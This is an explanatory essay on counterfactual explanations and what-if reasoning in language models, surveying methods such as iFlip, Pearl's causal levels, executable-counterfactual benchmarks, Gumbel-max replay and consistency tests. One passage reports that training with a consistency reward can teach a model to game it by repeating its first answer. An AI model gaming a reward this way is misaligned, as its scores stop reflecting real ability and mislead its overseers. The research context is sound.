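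Inputs also differ in difficulty. Suppose each try has a 55% chance of success for half of the inputs and a 5% chance for the other half. The average is still 30%, but nine tries will produce a valid edit for almost all of the easy inputs and only 37% of the hard ones. The overall success rate is then 68%, compared with the 96% that the formula gives when every input has a 30% chance.

### Revising with feedback

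A search can also use a failed edit to help write the next one. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) does this with a method called iFlip. A large language model writes the edits, and a separate classifier determines whether they work. The classifier is BERT, a much smaller and older language model, fine-tuned for each task. The edits therefore explain BERT's decisions and are not self-explanations, but the same procedure could use one model in both roles.

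The classifier first labels the original text. The writer receives the text, its label and a target label, and produces a draft. If the classifier gives the draft the target label, the search stops. Otherwise, the writer receives the original text, the failed draft and some feedback, and revises the draft, up to five times.

The experimenters compared several kinds of feedback. One is the classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen label. If this falls from 0.95 to 0.60 between drafts, the edits are probably bringing the text closer to a label change. Another is a list of the words that contributed most to the classifier's label, according to SHAP or one of three similar methods. The writer can also critique its own draft in writing. A combined version uses confidence, SHAP and the critique.

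The iFlip paper compares its method with three existing ones. FIZLE prompts the model once for a small edit that flips the label. CGG also prompts it once, but includes the most important quarter of the words in the prompt. Causal What-Ifs has the model revise its edit repeatedly by reflecting on it, without feedback from the classifier.

The table shows results when the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 writes the edits. The news task sorts articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. Similarity compares the meaning of the edit with that of the original, and identical texts score 1. Perplexity measures how unlikely the edit's words are according to GPT-2, an early language model, so lower scores suggest more fluent text.

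| Method | Reviews: flip rate | Similarity | Perplexity | News: flip rate | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE | 92% | 0.87 | 35 | 42% | 0.71 | 57 |
| CGG | 89% | 0.87 | 53 | 53% | 0.69 | 122 |
| Causal What-Ifs | 92% | 0.79 | 32 | 64% | 0.46 | 44 |
| iFlip, confidence | 99.6% | 0.88 | 35 | 89% | 0.47 | 44 |
| iFlip, written critique | 99.6% | 0.90 | 37 | 90% | 0.53 | 64 |
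| iFlip, combined | 100% | 0.90 | 34 | 97.5% | 0.46 | 66 |

On film reviews, Llama's first draft nearly always flipped the label, which left little room for improvement. On news, iFlip flipped far more labels than FIZLE, but its edits were much less similar to the originals. Wang and colleagues report that, averaged over all tasks and all the models that wrote edits, the flip rate rose by 79% in relative terms and similarity fell by 5%, though the loss of similarity was larger on news.

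Three people who rated edits of ten news articles also preferred iFlip. On a six-point scale, they gave its edits an average of 5.1 for overall satisfaction, against 2.9 for FIZLE and 2.7 for CGG.

On tasks with more than two labels, these flip rates may overstate validity. In one published example, the target label for a pair of sentences was "contradiction", but the edit changed the label from "neutral" to "entailment".

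The news results also show that some inputs are much harder than others. Llama averaged only 0.80 revisions per article. If every attempt on every article had the same chance of success, that average would imply a chance of about 55%, and at most about 2% of articles would still have their original label at the end. In fact, 10 to 15% of articles did with any single kind of feedback.

### How much the feedback helps

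Much of iFlip's advantage seems to come from repeated attempts. When the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 wrote the counterfactuals, a single request through FIZLE flipped 31% of the news labels. Repeated revision flipped 74% without feedback and between 73% and 80% with it, depending on the kind of feedback. The prompts also differed, so repetition may not account for the whole increase from 31% to 74%.

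Feedback made more difference on a task where the writer had to edit one sentence to change whether a second sentence follows from it. The flip rate was 51% without feedback and 66% when the writer saw the classifier's confidence. It was 56 to 62% with four different lists of important words, but 67% with a list of randomly chosen words. This suggests that feedback can help just by prompting the writer to try something different, even if it contains no useful information about the classifier.

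Written critiques also take longer than confidence scores. For the news task, OLMo took 17.9 hours with critiques and 7.3 hours with confidence scores, and the confidence scores led to a higher flip rate.

### Examples that have already passed

Testing can also come before the model writes its edit. In *FITCF*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) gave the model examples of edits that had already worked. They used BERT to identify the important words because language models sometimes list words that aren't in the text. This happened in 64.5% of the lists that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 produced for news articles.

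The experimenters first had a language model edit a varied set of texts, using the words that were important to BERT's classification of each text. They discarded every edit that didn't change BERT's label, then put eight or ten of the remaining pairs of original and edited texts into the prompt as examples for a new edit.

With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on news, the flip rate was between 39% and 77%, depending on the method of choosing important words, compared with 22% for FIZLE. The number of examples mattered most, and halving it reduced the flip rate to between 14% and 18%. Leaving out the check on the examples lowered the flip rate by 5 percentage points or less with three of the four methods of choosing words, but by 43 points with the fourth.

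These experiments are closer to self-explanation than iFlip because the same language model wrote the edit and gave the final label. However, the important words came from BERT and may not be the ones that affected Qwen's label. The method also doesn't test the new edit, so a user still has to test it.

### What a tested edit can establish

A tested edit gives the user a true statement about how the model behaves. If the bank tells Ana that its model would approve her at £51,000, the bank knows this because someone ran the model at that income, and the model didn't have to predict its own output.

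The statement is only as reliable as the test. If a model's labels vary between runs, a search that tries many candidates is likely to find one that passes by luck. Suppose nine candidates each get the target label only 10% of the time. If each is checked once, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. Running the successful edit several more times would expose most of these lucky passes. The statement also applies only to the model that did the checking. In *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), even the best judge models gave results far from those of human participants.

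A successful search is not evidence that the model can predict its own decision boundary, because the tests reveal where the boundary lies. But if a model regularly needed fewer tries to flip its own label than equally capable models needed to flip that label, this would suggest that it has privileged access to the boundary.

A search also doesn't guarantee a small edit, because it usually stops at the first edit that works. In the iFlip experiments, Wang and colleagues found that similarity to the original declined with each revision and fell faster after the fourth. Letting the model keep revising after a success didn't solve this, because later revisions often undid the flip. For OLMo with confidence feedback, continuing lowered the flip rate on film reviews from 96% to 68%. A search that saved every valid draft could continue without losing the flip, then return the draft with the smallest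 edit.

The search could then shrink the draft edit by restoring the original words one at a time and keeping each restoration that preserves the new label. One pass over an edit that changes 12 words takes 12 runs. The search can repeat this until it can't restore any more words, but an entirely different edit might still be smaller.

Only an exhaustive search can show that no smaller edit exists. Mayne and colleagues could run one on their small tables, but a loan form with 20 questions and ten possible answers to each has 10²⁰ combinations, so a bank searching on Ana's behalf will usually have to accept the smallest edit it has found.

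## Textual and executable counterfactuals

Running the bank's model on Ana's application with her income raised to £51,000 shows how the model treats such an application, but not quite whether it would have approved Ana on the day she applied. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so chance may have contributed to her refusal, and a new run makes new random choices. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation separates these two questions. Some researchers now use it to argue that many tests of counterfactual reasoning in language models are easier than their name suggests.

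### Three levels of question

In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, Pearl (2019) sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. The lowest is association, which covers what one observation suggests about another. For example, a shop can learn from its sales records alone that shoppers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. Pearl writes P(y | x) for the probability of y given that we observe x.

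The next level, intervention, concerns the effects of actions. A shop that wants to know what will happen if it doubles its prices can't rely on old records, because market conditions may have been different when prices were last that high. It can run an experiment instead. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when someone sets x rather than just observing it.

Counterfactuals are the top level of Pearl's causal hierarchy and concern a particular case that has already happened. For example, if Joe left college after two years and earns a certain salary, a counterfactual question is what he would earn if he had finished. Pearl writes the probability of a counterfactual as P(yₓ | x′, y′), the chance that y would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ actually happened.

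Experiments can't settle every question at the top level. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, asks what share of the patients who recovered after treatment would not have recovered without it. In an invented example, 60% of patients recover with a drug and 40% recover without it. The share is one in three if everyone who would recover untreated also recovers with the drug, but it is 100% if the drug prevents recovery in everyone who would recover untreated. A larger trial wouldn't show which is true, because nobody can treat the same patient both ways.

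Answering such a question requires a model of how the outcome comes about, including background conditions that nobody observed. Pearl's procedure has three steps. The first, abduction, is to infer the probable hidden conditions from what happened. The second, intervention (Pearl calls it "action"), is to change the fact in question and leave the rest of the model alone. The third, prediction, is to run the changed model under the inferred conditions.

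Most people accept that if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did, but few accept that if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have. Pearl explains that in the first sentence we hold Kennedy's death fixed, so someone else must have killed him. In the second, we go back to before the shot, remove it and let events run again, so Kennedy might survive.

Lewis judged counterfactuals by how similar whole possible worlds are to ours, while Pearl relies on the mechanisms that produce events. Pearl also starts with a change and asks for the outcome, which is the reverse of a counterfactual explanation.

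### A program with a hidden number

In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue that many tests described as counterfactual skip abduction. They cite an experiment in which Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 add numbers in base 9, where 27 plus 62 is 100 instead of 89. The task is unfamiliar, but it states every relevant fact, so the model only has to recompute the sum under a new rule. This puts the question on Pearl's second level.

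The criticism mainly concerns how to interpret these tests. Vashishtha and colleagues acknowledge that much of this work was about robustness or bias and was never intended to be counterfactual in the causal sense. Base-9 addition is still a reasonable test of whether a model has learned arithmetic or only memorized common sums, but a model could add perfectly in base 9 and be unable to infer a hidden cause.

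To test that ability, they generate short Python functions that use a number the model doesn't see. One published function picks a whole number r from 2 to 8. If the input x is greater than 15, it returns x + r when r is below 5 and r × x otherwise. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x. When run with x = 20, the function returned 24. What would it have returned with x = 10 and everything else unchanged?

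The table lists every possibility. The last two columns are for a harder version of the question.

| Hidden r | Output at x = 20 | Output at x = 10 | x = 20, modulo 5 | x = 10, modulo 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 | −8 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 23 | −7 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 24 | −6 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 100 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 120 | −4 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 140 | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | 160 | −2 | 0 | 3 |

The abduction step yields r = 4, the only value that gives 24 at x = 20. The intervention then sets x to 10, and the prediction is 4 − 10 = −6. Without abduction, a solver could say only that the answer lies between −8 and −2.

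Vashishtha and colleagues pair each counterfactual question with an interventional version that reveals r. Both versions use the same code and arithmetic, so any difference in scores should come from having to infer r. Models do much worse when they have to infer it.

### When several answers are right

In real life, an observation often has more than one possible cause. To imitate this, the experimenters end their training functions with a modulo operation, which returns the remainder after division. Adding "modulo 5" to the function above gives the last two columns of the table. (In Python, remainders on division by 5 are never negative, so −4 modulo 5 is 1.)

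Suppose the modified function returned 0 at x = 20. The hidden number could then be 5, 6, 7 or 8, so the right answer for x = 10 is the whole set of possible outputs, {0, 1, 2, 3}.

The experimenters score answers in two ways. Exact match gives credit only for the complete set with nothing added. F1 gives partial credit by combining precision, the share of the given answers that are right, with recall, the share of the right answers that the model gave:

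F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A model that answers only 0 has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/4. Its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4, and its exact match is 0. The low F1 seems fair, since the model found only one of the four possibilities. But a model that lists all five possible remainders, without looking at the observation, has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.89. Its exact match is still 0, so exact match is better evidence than F1 that a model inferred the hidden number.

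The set of correct answers also depends on which hidden values are possible. If r could also be 9, that value would still produce the observed 0, and 4 would also be a correct answer. The example function specifies the range of r, but the published prompts for the harder tasks pass the hidden numbers in as arguments and give no range for them. A solver might therefore reason correctly and still consider values that the experimenters had ruled out.

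The same approach works for word problems, as long as a program computes the answer. In one of Vashishtha and colleagues' problems, Ravi orders catering trays at $68 each, with a 14% discount on the trays and an unstated service fee per tray. Six trays cost $353.88 in total, and the task is to find what 11 would have cost.

Six discounted trays cost 6 × 68 × 0.86 = $350.88. The remaining $3 is the fee, or 50 cents per tray, so eleven trays cost 11 × 68 × 0.86 + 11 × 0.50 = $648.78.

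Every charge in this problem is per tray, so the solver can also multiply $353.88 by 11/6 and get $648.78 without working out the fee. A correct answer here is therefore weak evidence of abduction. A flat fee for the whole order, which the experimenters also use, would block this shortcut.

### What-if questions in prose

Most what-if questions people care about don't come with a program to run. For *CoBe*, Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues wrote 2,377 short scenarios and asked models to rewrite each one as if an event had gone differently. Three leading models, GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 54%.

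In one scenario, Professor Vance has noticed that the sky stays clear whenever he listens to classical music on his way to the observatory. One night he drives in silence, and clouds hide a rare comet. The model has to rewrite the story as if he had listened to music. Gemini's version had a clear sky, but the expected answer keeps the clouds because music doesn't affect the weather.

In another example, a surgeon sees a broken thigh bone on a scan and schedules an operation. Asked what would have happened if the surgeon had recommended physiotherapy, Claude replaced the fracture with a soft-tissue injury. That makes the recommendation sensible but changes the past to fit the new decision. In Pearl's procedure, the bone stays broken and only the consequences of the decision change.

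Such answers are difficult to grade. In the expected version of the surgeon's story, the baffled staff report the matter to the medical board, but many other things could happen. Raghavan and colleagues therefore list what should change in each scenario and what should stay the same, rather than comparing answers with a single reference text. Claude Opus 4.7 judges whether a response meets every criterion. They report high agreement between this judge and three human experts, although the judge is also one of the models under test.

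The criteria can rest on unstated assumptions. In a third scenario, rain leaves a field too wet for Timmy's soccer practice. The expected answer is that practice would have gone ahead if he had been due to play badminton instead. This assumes an indoor court, which is likely but not stated.

Raghavan and colleagues tried three wordings of each request and the scores barely differed, so they conclude that the models lack the ability and aren't misreading the question. However, all three wordings required the model to rewrite a passage. A person rewriting a story might also change earlier events to keep it coherent, so some failures could come from reading the task differently. Asking the models to list what would and wouldn't have changed would help separate the two explanations.

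### Where self-explanations belong

The table compares the two kinds of what-if question with the usual check on a model's explanation of its own decision.

| | What settles the answer | Is there hidden state to infer? | How ambiguous is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual counterfactual | Human or model judges, using written criteria | Often, such as whether a court is indoors | Often very, because the text leaves out background facts |
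| Executable counterfactual | Running the program with every hidden value that fits the observation | Yes, unless there is a shortcut | Hardly at all if the possible hidden values are stated |
| Model's edit of its own input | Running the model on the edited input | No, when the question is how it labels that input now | Little, apart from random variation between runs |

A computer can check counterfactual self-explanations, as it can executable counterfactuals. But giving a model the edited input in a fresh context is only an intervention, because it doesn't require inferring anything about the original run.

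This doesn't make the task easier for the model that writes the edit. A model that answers a question about a Python function can read the code. When it predicts its own label, the function is the model itself, and it has no comparable code to read. High scores on executable counterfactuals therefore wouldn't show that a model can find its own decision boundary, and missing that boundary doesn't show that the model is bad at abduction.

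Mayne and colleagues ran most of their models at a temperature of 0, where a model always picks the most probable word. Because there are no random draws to hold fixed, rerunning the model on a changed input is enough to answer both the interventional question and Pearl's counterfactual one. At higher temperatures, the random draws play the same role as the hidden number r in the program, so a counterfactual in Pearl's sense has to keep them the same while the input changes.

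### Replaying the random draws

Oberst and Sontag developed a way to do this for simulated medical treatment in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019). Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues applied it to text in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024), as did Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024).

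Let pₜ be the model's probability for token t, where a token is a word or part of a word. The Gumbel-max method draws a separate random number uₜ for each token and picks the token with the highest total:

next token = arg max (ln pₜ + uₜ).

The random numbers uₜ come from the Gumbel distribution, which ensures that each token is chosen with exactly its probability pₜ. They are the only source of randomness. To get a counterfactual, one changes the prompt, recomputes the probabilities with the model, and adds the same random numbers as before.

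With two labels, the method selects "high risk" whenever the decision margin, ln p(high) − ln p(low), is greater than a hidden threshold, u(low) − u(high). Suppose a model gives "high risk" a probability of 0.90, a margin of about 2.2, and outputs that label. If an edit then lowers the probability to 0.60, the margin falls to about 0.4, and a fresh run will give "low risk" 40% of the time.

The counterfactual answer differs because we know from the first run that the threshold was below 2.2. The threshold is below 2.2 in 90% of all draws and between 0.4 and 2.2 in 30% of all draws, so the chance that the edit would have flipped this particular label is 30/90, or one in three. If the edit had instead raised the probability to 0.95, the label could not have flipped with the same draw, although a fresh run would still give "low risk" 5% of the time.

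Oberst and Sontag use the term counterfactual stability for the property that an outcome can switch to an alternative only if that alternative has become more likely relative to the original outcome. This is an assumption about how chance works, and data cannot confirm it.

Two samplers can behave identically in every experiment yet give different counterfactuals. Suppose four outcomes have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20. One way to sample them is to divide the line from 0 to 1 into four stretches of those lengths and pick a random point. Suppose the second outcome occurs, so the point lies between 0.25 and 0.50. An intervention then changes the probabilities to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. If the sampler arranges the stretches in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the same point now gives the third outcome. If it uses the order 1, 2, 4, 3, the point gives the fourth.

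Neither answer is very intuitive, since the second outcome is as likely as before. The Gumbel-max method keeps it 77% of the time and otherwise switches to the fourth, whose probability rose. Nobody in medicine can look up which mechanism nature uses, but a language model's sampler is software, so its operator can find out how it works or choose one that behaves like the Gumbel-max method.

The replay also needs the original random numbers. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at every step. For text whose random numbers weren't saved, Ravfogel and colleagues sample values that would have made the model write exactly that text, which is a form of abduction. Many sets of values fit, so one text can have several counterfactuals. Their method needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

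Chatzi and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 write a story about a sea captain called Lyra, then changed her name in the first sentence to Maeve and had the model write the rest again. When the model used new random numbers, the next sentence differed from the original after a few words. When it reused the original random numbers, the next sentence was identical, but the story diverged soon afterwards. Lyra's story ends in regret, while Maeve finds her lost love. Because the random numbers were the same, the change of name must have caused the different ending.

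Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object that this method preserves tokens when it should preserve meanings. In their example, a model playing a game meets a bear and picks option 2, "hide". In the counterfactual version, it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face the lion. Replaying the random numbers favors option 2 again, which makes a cautious player look reckless. They propose inferring whether the player was cautious and holding that fixed. The problem matters less for labels such as "high risk", which mean the same thing before and after an edit.

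Reusing the same random numbers is also a problem for long answers, because each number is tied to a position in the text. If an edit makes the model's reasoning one token longer, every later number applies to a different token than before, so reusing the numbers means little by the time the model reaches its label.

When a model acts on an external system, the outcome also depends on randomness outside the model. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) studied an agent that configures a mobile network from written instructions. To estimate what a different instruction would have led to, they reused the model's random numbers and inferred the network's hidden conditions from its recorded performance. Over 100 test cases, the average error in the predicted data rate was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for rerunning everything with the new instruction.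 They could measure these errors because the network was simulated and could be rerun with the same random seed.

### What each kind of question is good for

Executable counterfactuals are useful for testing whether a model can infer a hidden cause. A program can generate thousands of them, with answers, for testing and training. They can't show whether a model knows which facts matter in an ordinary situation, because the code lists every relevant fact. Prose questions are closer to tasks such as helping a hospital review past cases, although their scores depend more on the judge.

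An applicant who plans to reapply for a loan needs only an intervention. Ana's next application will involve new random draws, so she needs to know how often the model approves someone like her at £51,000. Running the model repeatedly on the edited input measures this rate.

Replaying the random draws helps explain an output that has already occurred, or find effects that don't show up in averages. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 invent census records for 114 people, in which men and women had the same median income. When the researchers changed a person's sex and replayed the draws, income stayed the same or fell for most men, and stayed the same or rose for most women.

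A lawsuit may also depend on a single past decision. Pearl notes that civil courts hold a defendant responsible if, more likely than not, the injury would have been avoided without the defendant's action. Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant, and in repeated runs it refuses 60% of the time, but only 45% when the applicant's race alone is changed. These runs show that the model discriminates. Under counterfactual stability, though, the chance that race made the difference in this refusal is (60 − 45)/60, or 25%, well below the 50% that "more likely than not" requires it to exceed. Without that assumption, the two rates are compatible with any figure from 25% to 92%, so the answer could depend on how the bank's software turns random numbers into words.

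## How models perform on executable counterfactuals

Vashishtha and colleagues reported at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, that models are 25 to 40% less accurate when they have to infer a program's hidden number than when the question reveals it. This range is for strong models from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

The experimenters tested models on four types of program, with about 500 questions on each. Short branching programs contain a few if-else choices, like the function worked through above. Long ones have more statements and more deeply nested choices. The third type has three hidden numbers instead of one and adds simple loops. The fourth uses while-loops, which repeat a block of code while a condition holds. The experimenters had each model answer every question three times and instructed it to reason about the code without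 running it.

The table gives exact-match scores, in percent, for questions that concealed the hidden numbers.

| Model | Released | Short branches | Long branches | Three hidden numbers | While-loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 26 | 33 | 42 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | September 2024 | 20 | 33 | 37 | 9 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | December 2024 | 22 | 29 | 36 | 4 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen, 32B | January 2025 | 69 | 78 | 48 | 63 |
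| o4-mini | April 2025 | 76 | 90 | 42 | 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 61 | 59 | 59 | 47 |

With the numbers revealed, reasoning models such as o4-mini were almost perfect, so concealing them lowered o4-mini's accuracy by about 10 points on long branches and nearly 60 on programs with three hidden numbers. Vashishtha and colleagues also write that reasoning models get less than half of the counterfactual questions right, but their table supports this only for programs with three hidden numbers. One output rarely determines three unknowns, so the lack of a stated range probably lowers accuracy most on these programs.

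Models that don't reason at length did worst on while-loops. Most scored below 10% with the number concealed, though they could score over 70% with it revealed.

Some of the drop comes from the extra work required when the number is hidden. If the number is revealed, the model has to work out the function's output only once. If it is hidden, several values may fit, and exact match requires the right output for all of them. A model that works out an output correctly 95% of the time would get four in a row right only 81% of the time. Many of the answers that failed were partly right. On short branches, GPT-4o had an F1 of 51 but an exact match of 26, and o4-mini had an F1 of 91 but an exact match of 76.

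The word problems with a hidden cost avoid this complication because each has a single answer. Scores still fell by 7 to 25 percentage points for all eight models in that comparison, which left out o4-mini and Claude. GPT-4o went from 93% to 69%, Llama 3.3 from 95% to 82%, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen from 80% to 73%. These smaller drops are cleaner evidence that inferring a hidden value is hard in itself, though they may understate the difficulty because some of the problems can be solved with the shortcut of scaling up the total.

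### Trial and error as a method

One published while-loop question shows why these programs are hard to work backward through. The function keeps two running totals, both starting at zero, and loops x times, counting the passes from 0. On each pass, it adds the hidden number r plus the count to the first total, and twice the count to the second. If the first total is then larger than the second, it subtracts 5 from the first. After the loop, it adds the totals, divides by 5, drops any remainder and returns the result. Given that the function returned 36 with x = 10, the model has to work out what it would have returned with x = 8.

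No simple formula gives r, because the number of times the function subtracts 5 depends on r. Algebra narrows the possibilities to the whole numbers from 5 to 9, but the solver has to run the loop to choose among them. The results at x = 10 are 34 for r = 5 and r = 6, 35 for r = 7 and r = 8, and 36 for r = 9. So r is 9, and the answer for x = 8 is 23. Finding r this way takes 50 passes through the loop. Computing the answer takes eight more, which are the only passes needed when r is given.

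Vashishtha and colleagues found three patterns of failure in the models' written reasoning. In some responses, the models listed every possible hidden value and ran the program on each. In others, they assumed a value, such as r = 3, reasoning that the problem would otherwise be too complex. In the rest, they split the problem into more and more cases, many of them unnecessary.

A model makes a mistake if it assumes a value, because this ignores the observation. Needless case-splitting wastes effort and gives the model more chances to make errors. But enumeration is a correct method when there are few enough possible values to test them all. If r can only be a whole number from 2 to 8, testing all seven values is a complete abduction because it finds every value that fits.

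This matters for one of the paper's main conclusions, that larger models compute better but are no better at abduction. That conclusion rests on ratings by o4-mini, which scored each response from 1 to 5 on planning and on execution. Larger Qwen 2.5 models scored higher on execution, but the 7-billion-parameter model scored higher on planning than the 32-billion one for three of the four program types, and higher than the 72-billion one for two.

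On the planning rubric, a response scores 5 if it uses an equation to work back to the hidden value and then runs the program forward. It scores 3 if it sets out to do this but falls back on enumerating values, and 1 if it starts by enumerating them. A larger model could therefore get a lower planning score by enumerating more often, even if it got more answers right. The ratings show that larger Qwen models don't follow the preferred plan more faithfully than smaller ones, but their exact-match scores were higher on all four types of program. With three hidden numbers, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 18%, the 32-billion model 35% and the 72-billion model 37%.

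Enumerating combinations by hand becomes impractical when there are too many. Three hidden numbers with 20 possible values each have 8,000 combinations, which a short script could test in well under a second. A model that could run code and knew the range could answer nearly all of these questions exactly. The prompt ruled out running code, so the scores measure how well a model can trace a program unaided.

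### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Vashishtha and colleagues also tried to teach the skill to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained the models only on short branching programs and used the other types to test whether the skill carried over.

One method was supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter Qwen wrote its reasoning for 5,500 questions, with up to eight attempts at each, and the smaller models learned to reproduce it. The other method was reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own reasoning and was rewarded only when its final set of answers was exactly right. These are the exact-match scores for the 7-billion-parameter model, in percent.

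| Program type | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short branches | 13.9 | 59.0 | 67.8 |
| Long branches | 28.2 | 41.7 | 58.3 |
| Three hidden numbers | 17.9 | 23.3 | 36.3 |
| While-loops | 3.3 | 2.1 | 8.1 |

Imitation worked well on familiar programs but worse as the programs became less familiar. Vashishtha and colleagues report that models trained this way fell back into the three failure patterns on harder questions. The teacher itself scored 63% on while-loops, so the student had learned what the teacher wrote about branches but not a method it could use on loops.

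The fall from 3.3% to 2.1% is only about six questions out of 480, so it is weak evidence that imitation did harm. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on while-loops after imitation, from 0.8% to 2.4%. It also did much better on short branches with imitation (44%) than with reinforcement learning (20%), perhaps because reinforcement learning gives a model few rewards to learn from when it rarely finds the right answer.

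Reinforcement learning improved every model on every type of program. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model roughly matched the untrained 72-billion-parameter model on the two hardest types and far outperformed it on the other two. The trained model still failed more than nine in ten while-loop questions. According to the o4-mini ratings, it usually had the right plan on the hardest programs but made mistakes in the calculation.

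The word problems give the clearest sign of a general skill. All three models improved on them after reinforcement learning on code, with larger gains for the larger models, while training by imitation lowered their scores. Some of the gain on branching programs could come from learning to list every possible answer rather than one. That can't explain the improvement on word problems, which have only one answer each, but practice at careful calculation could. Training another copy of the model on the same programs with the hidden number revealed would show how much of the improvement depends on abduction.

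### Conflicting scores for the models of 2026

All the models in these experiments were released in May 2025 or earlier. Results for models released in 2026 come from other tests of what-if reasoning, and the scores on one of those tests conflict.

*CounterBench*, by Chen, Singh and colleagues, contains 1,200 yes-or-no questions about events with made-up names such as "Ziklo". Each question states the causal links in a chain of five to nine events, then asks whether the last event would occur without the first. Half of the answers are yes, so guessing scores 50%. Vashishtha and colleagues count *CounterBench* among the tests that skip abduction, because the question states every causal link.

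In the original experiments, first released in February 2025, most of the ten models scored little better than chance. GPT-4o scored 53%, and GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question in four of the five categories. Chen and colleagues wrote a prompt called CoIn, which tells a model to extract the facts, infer the underlying conditions, apply the change, work forward and check each step. With it, GPT-4o scored 89% and DeepSeek-V3 rose from 52% to 92%. The models evidently contained most of the knowledge needed, but the plain question didn't elicit it.

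*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reported CounterBench scores of 77 to 86% for six newer models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored highest, followed by GPT-5.5 with 84%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80%. But *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, October 2026) reported scores of 49 to 52% for several frontier models on the same benchmark. Different prompts could explain a gap this large, since CoIn changed GPT-4o's score by 37 points. A model that answers "no" to every question would also score 50%.

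Clarke and colleagues also trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on surface features of the wording of questions from CLadder, an older benchmark. The classifier scored 79% on CounterBench, about as well as the models that Wang and colleagues tested. Even a score of 80% is therefore weak evidence that a model has reasoned about causes.

Most of Clarke and colleagues' paper is about CLadder, a benchmark whose questions a program generates from templates. Current reasoning models regularly score over 90% on it. But when the experimenters deleted all the probabilities needed to work out an answer, the models they tested still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Many questions about the average effect of a treatment give two probabilities first, and comparing them is enough to answer correctly. Clarke and colleagues think models have probably learned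 such patterns from copies of the benchmark in their training data.

Executable counterfactuals carry some of the same risk. Their programs also come from templates, eight for training and three or four for each test, and the code and data are public. A high score from a newer model would be more convincing on templates written after the model's release. But surface patterns help a model less here than on CLadder, because the answer is a set of numbers instead of a yes or no.

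### Changing a question and changing it back

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, proposed a test that needs no answer key. A model answers a question, changes something in the question and answers the new version. It then undoes the change and answers again. The first and third answers should match, and the model's double counterfactual consistency is the share of questions on which they do.

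The February 2026 paper covers six small open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. On grade-school mathematics, most were accurate more often than consistent. On questions about short Python functions, the reverse was generally true. Lin and colleagues suggest that the models have memorized much of the mathematics benchmark and can answer its questions without understanding how the answers depend on the facts.

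A model can pass this test while getting the counterfactual wrong. Suppose four train tickets cost £12 each and the model correctly gives a total of £48. It changes the number of tickets to five and answers £70 instead of £60. It then changes the number back to four and answers £48. The first and third answers match, so the model counts as consistent. A model can also fail because it restores the original question incorrectly, which happened in several of the published examples.

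The measure was more useful as a filter, with models retrying until their first and third answers agreed, which took about four attempts on average. Retrying improved accuracy on mathematics problems with an added condition. On altered Python questions, it helped the Llama models and hurt the others. Qwen models did worse on problems with distracting information when the prompt included worked examples, and better when it gave only instructions.

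Lin and colleagues also used consistency as a reward in training, with slightly larger gains on the mathematics problems. They warn that a model can learn to repeat its first answer, which is still in its context when it gives the third, and they stopped training early to prevent this. A fresh context removes the same weakness from tests of self-explanations. Lin and colleagues similarly suggest running the three steps separately, though this takes more computation.

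No step in this procedure involves inferring a hidden value. It tests whether a model can make a change and reverse it, which is closer to editing an input than to computing Pearl's full counterfactual.

### What-if questions without a single answer

Wang and colleagues designed WhatIfBench, a benchmark of 220 questions that no program could settle, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. Many of the questions come from internet forums about alternative history and imaginary worlds.

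GPT-5.4 graded each answer in two ways. It first broke the answer into claims and causal links, and checked whether the text supported each link. It then scored the answer against a list of requirements for that question, such as staying true to the premise and explaining the main mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two.

GPT-5.5 scored highest at 65%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 56%. The other three models scored between 52% and 55%. Among answers that scored below 60, the most common fault was a gap in the causal chain, which appeared in 49% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 60% to 70% of the other models'. Drifting from the premise was less common, at 15% for GPT-5.5 and 30% to 39% for the others.

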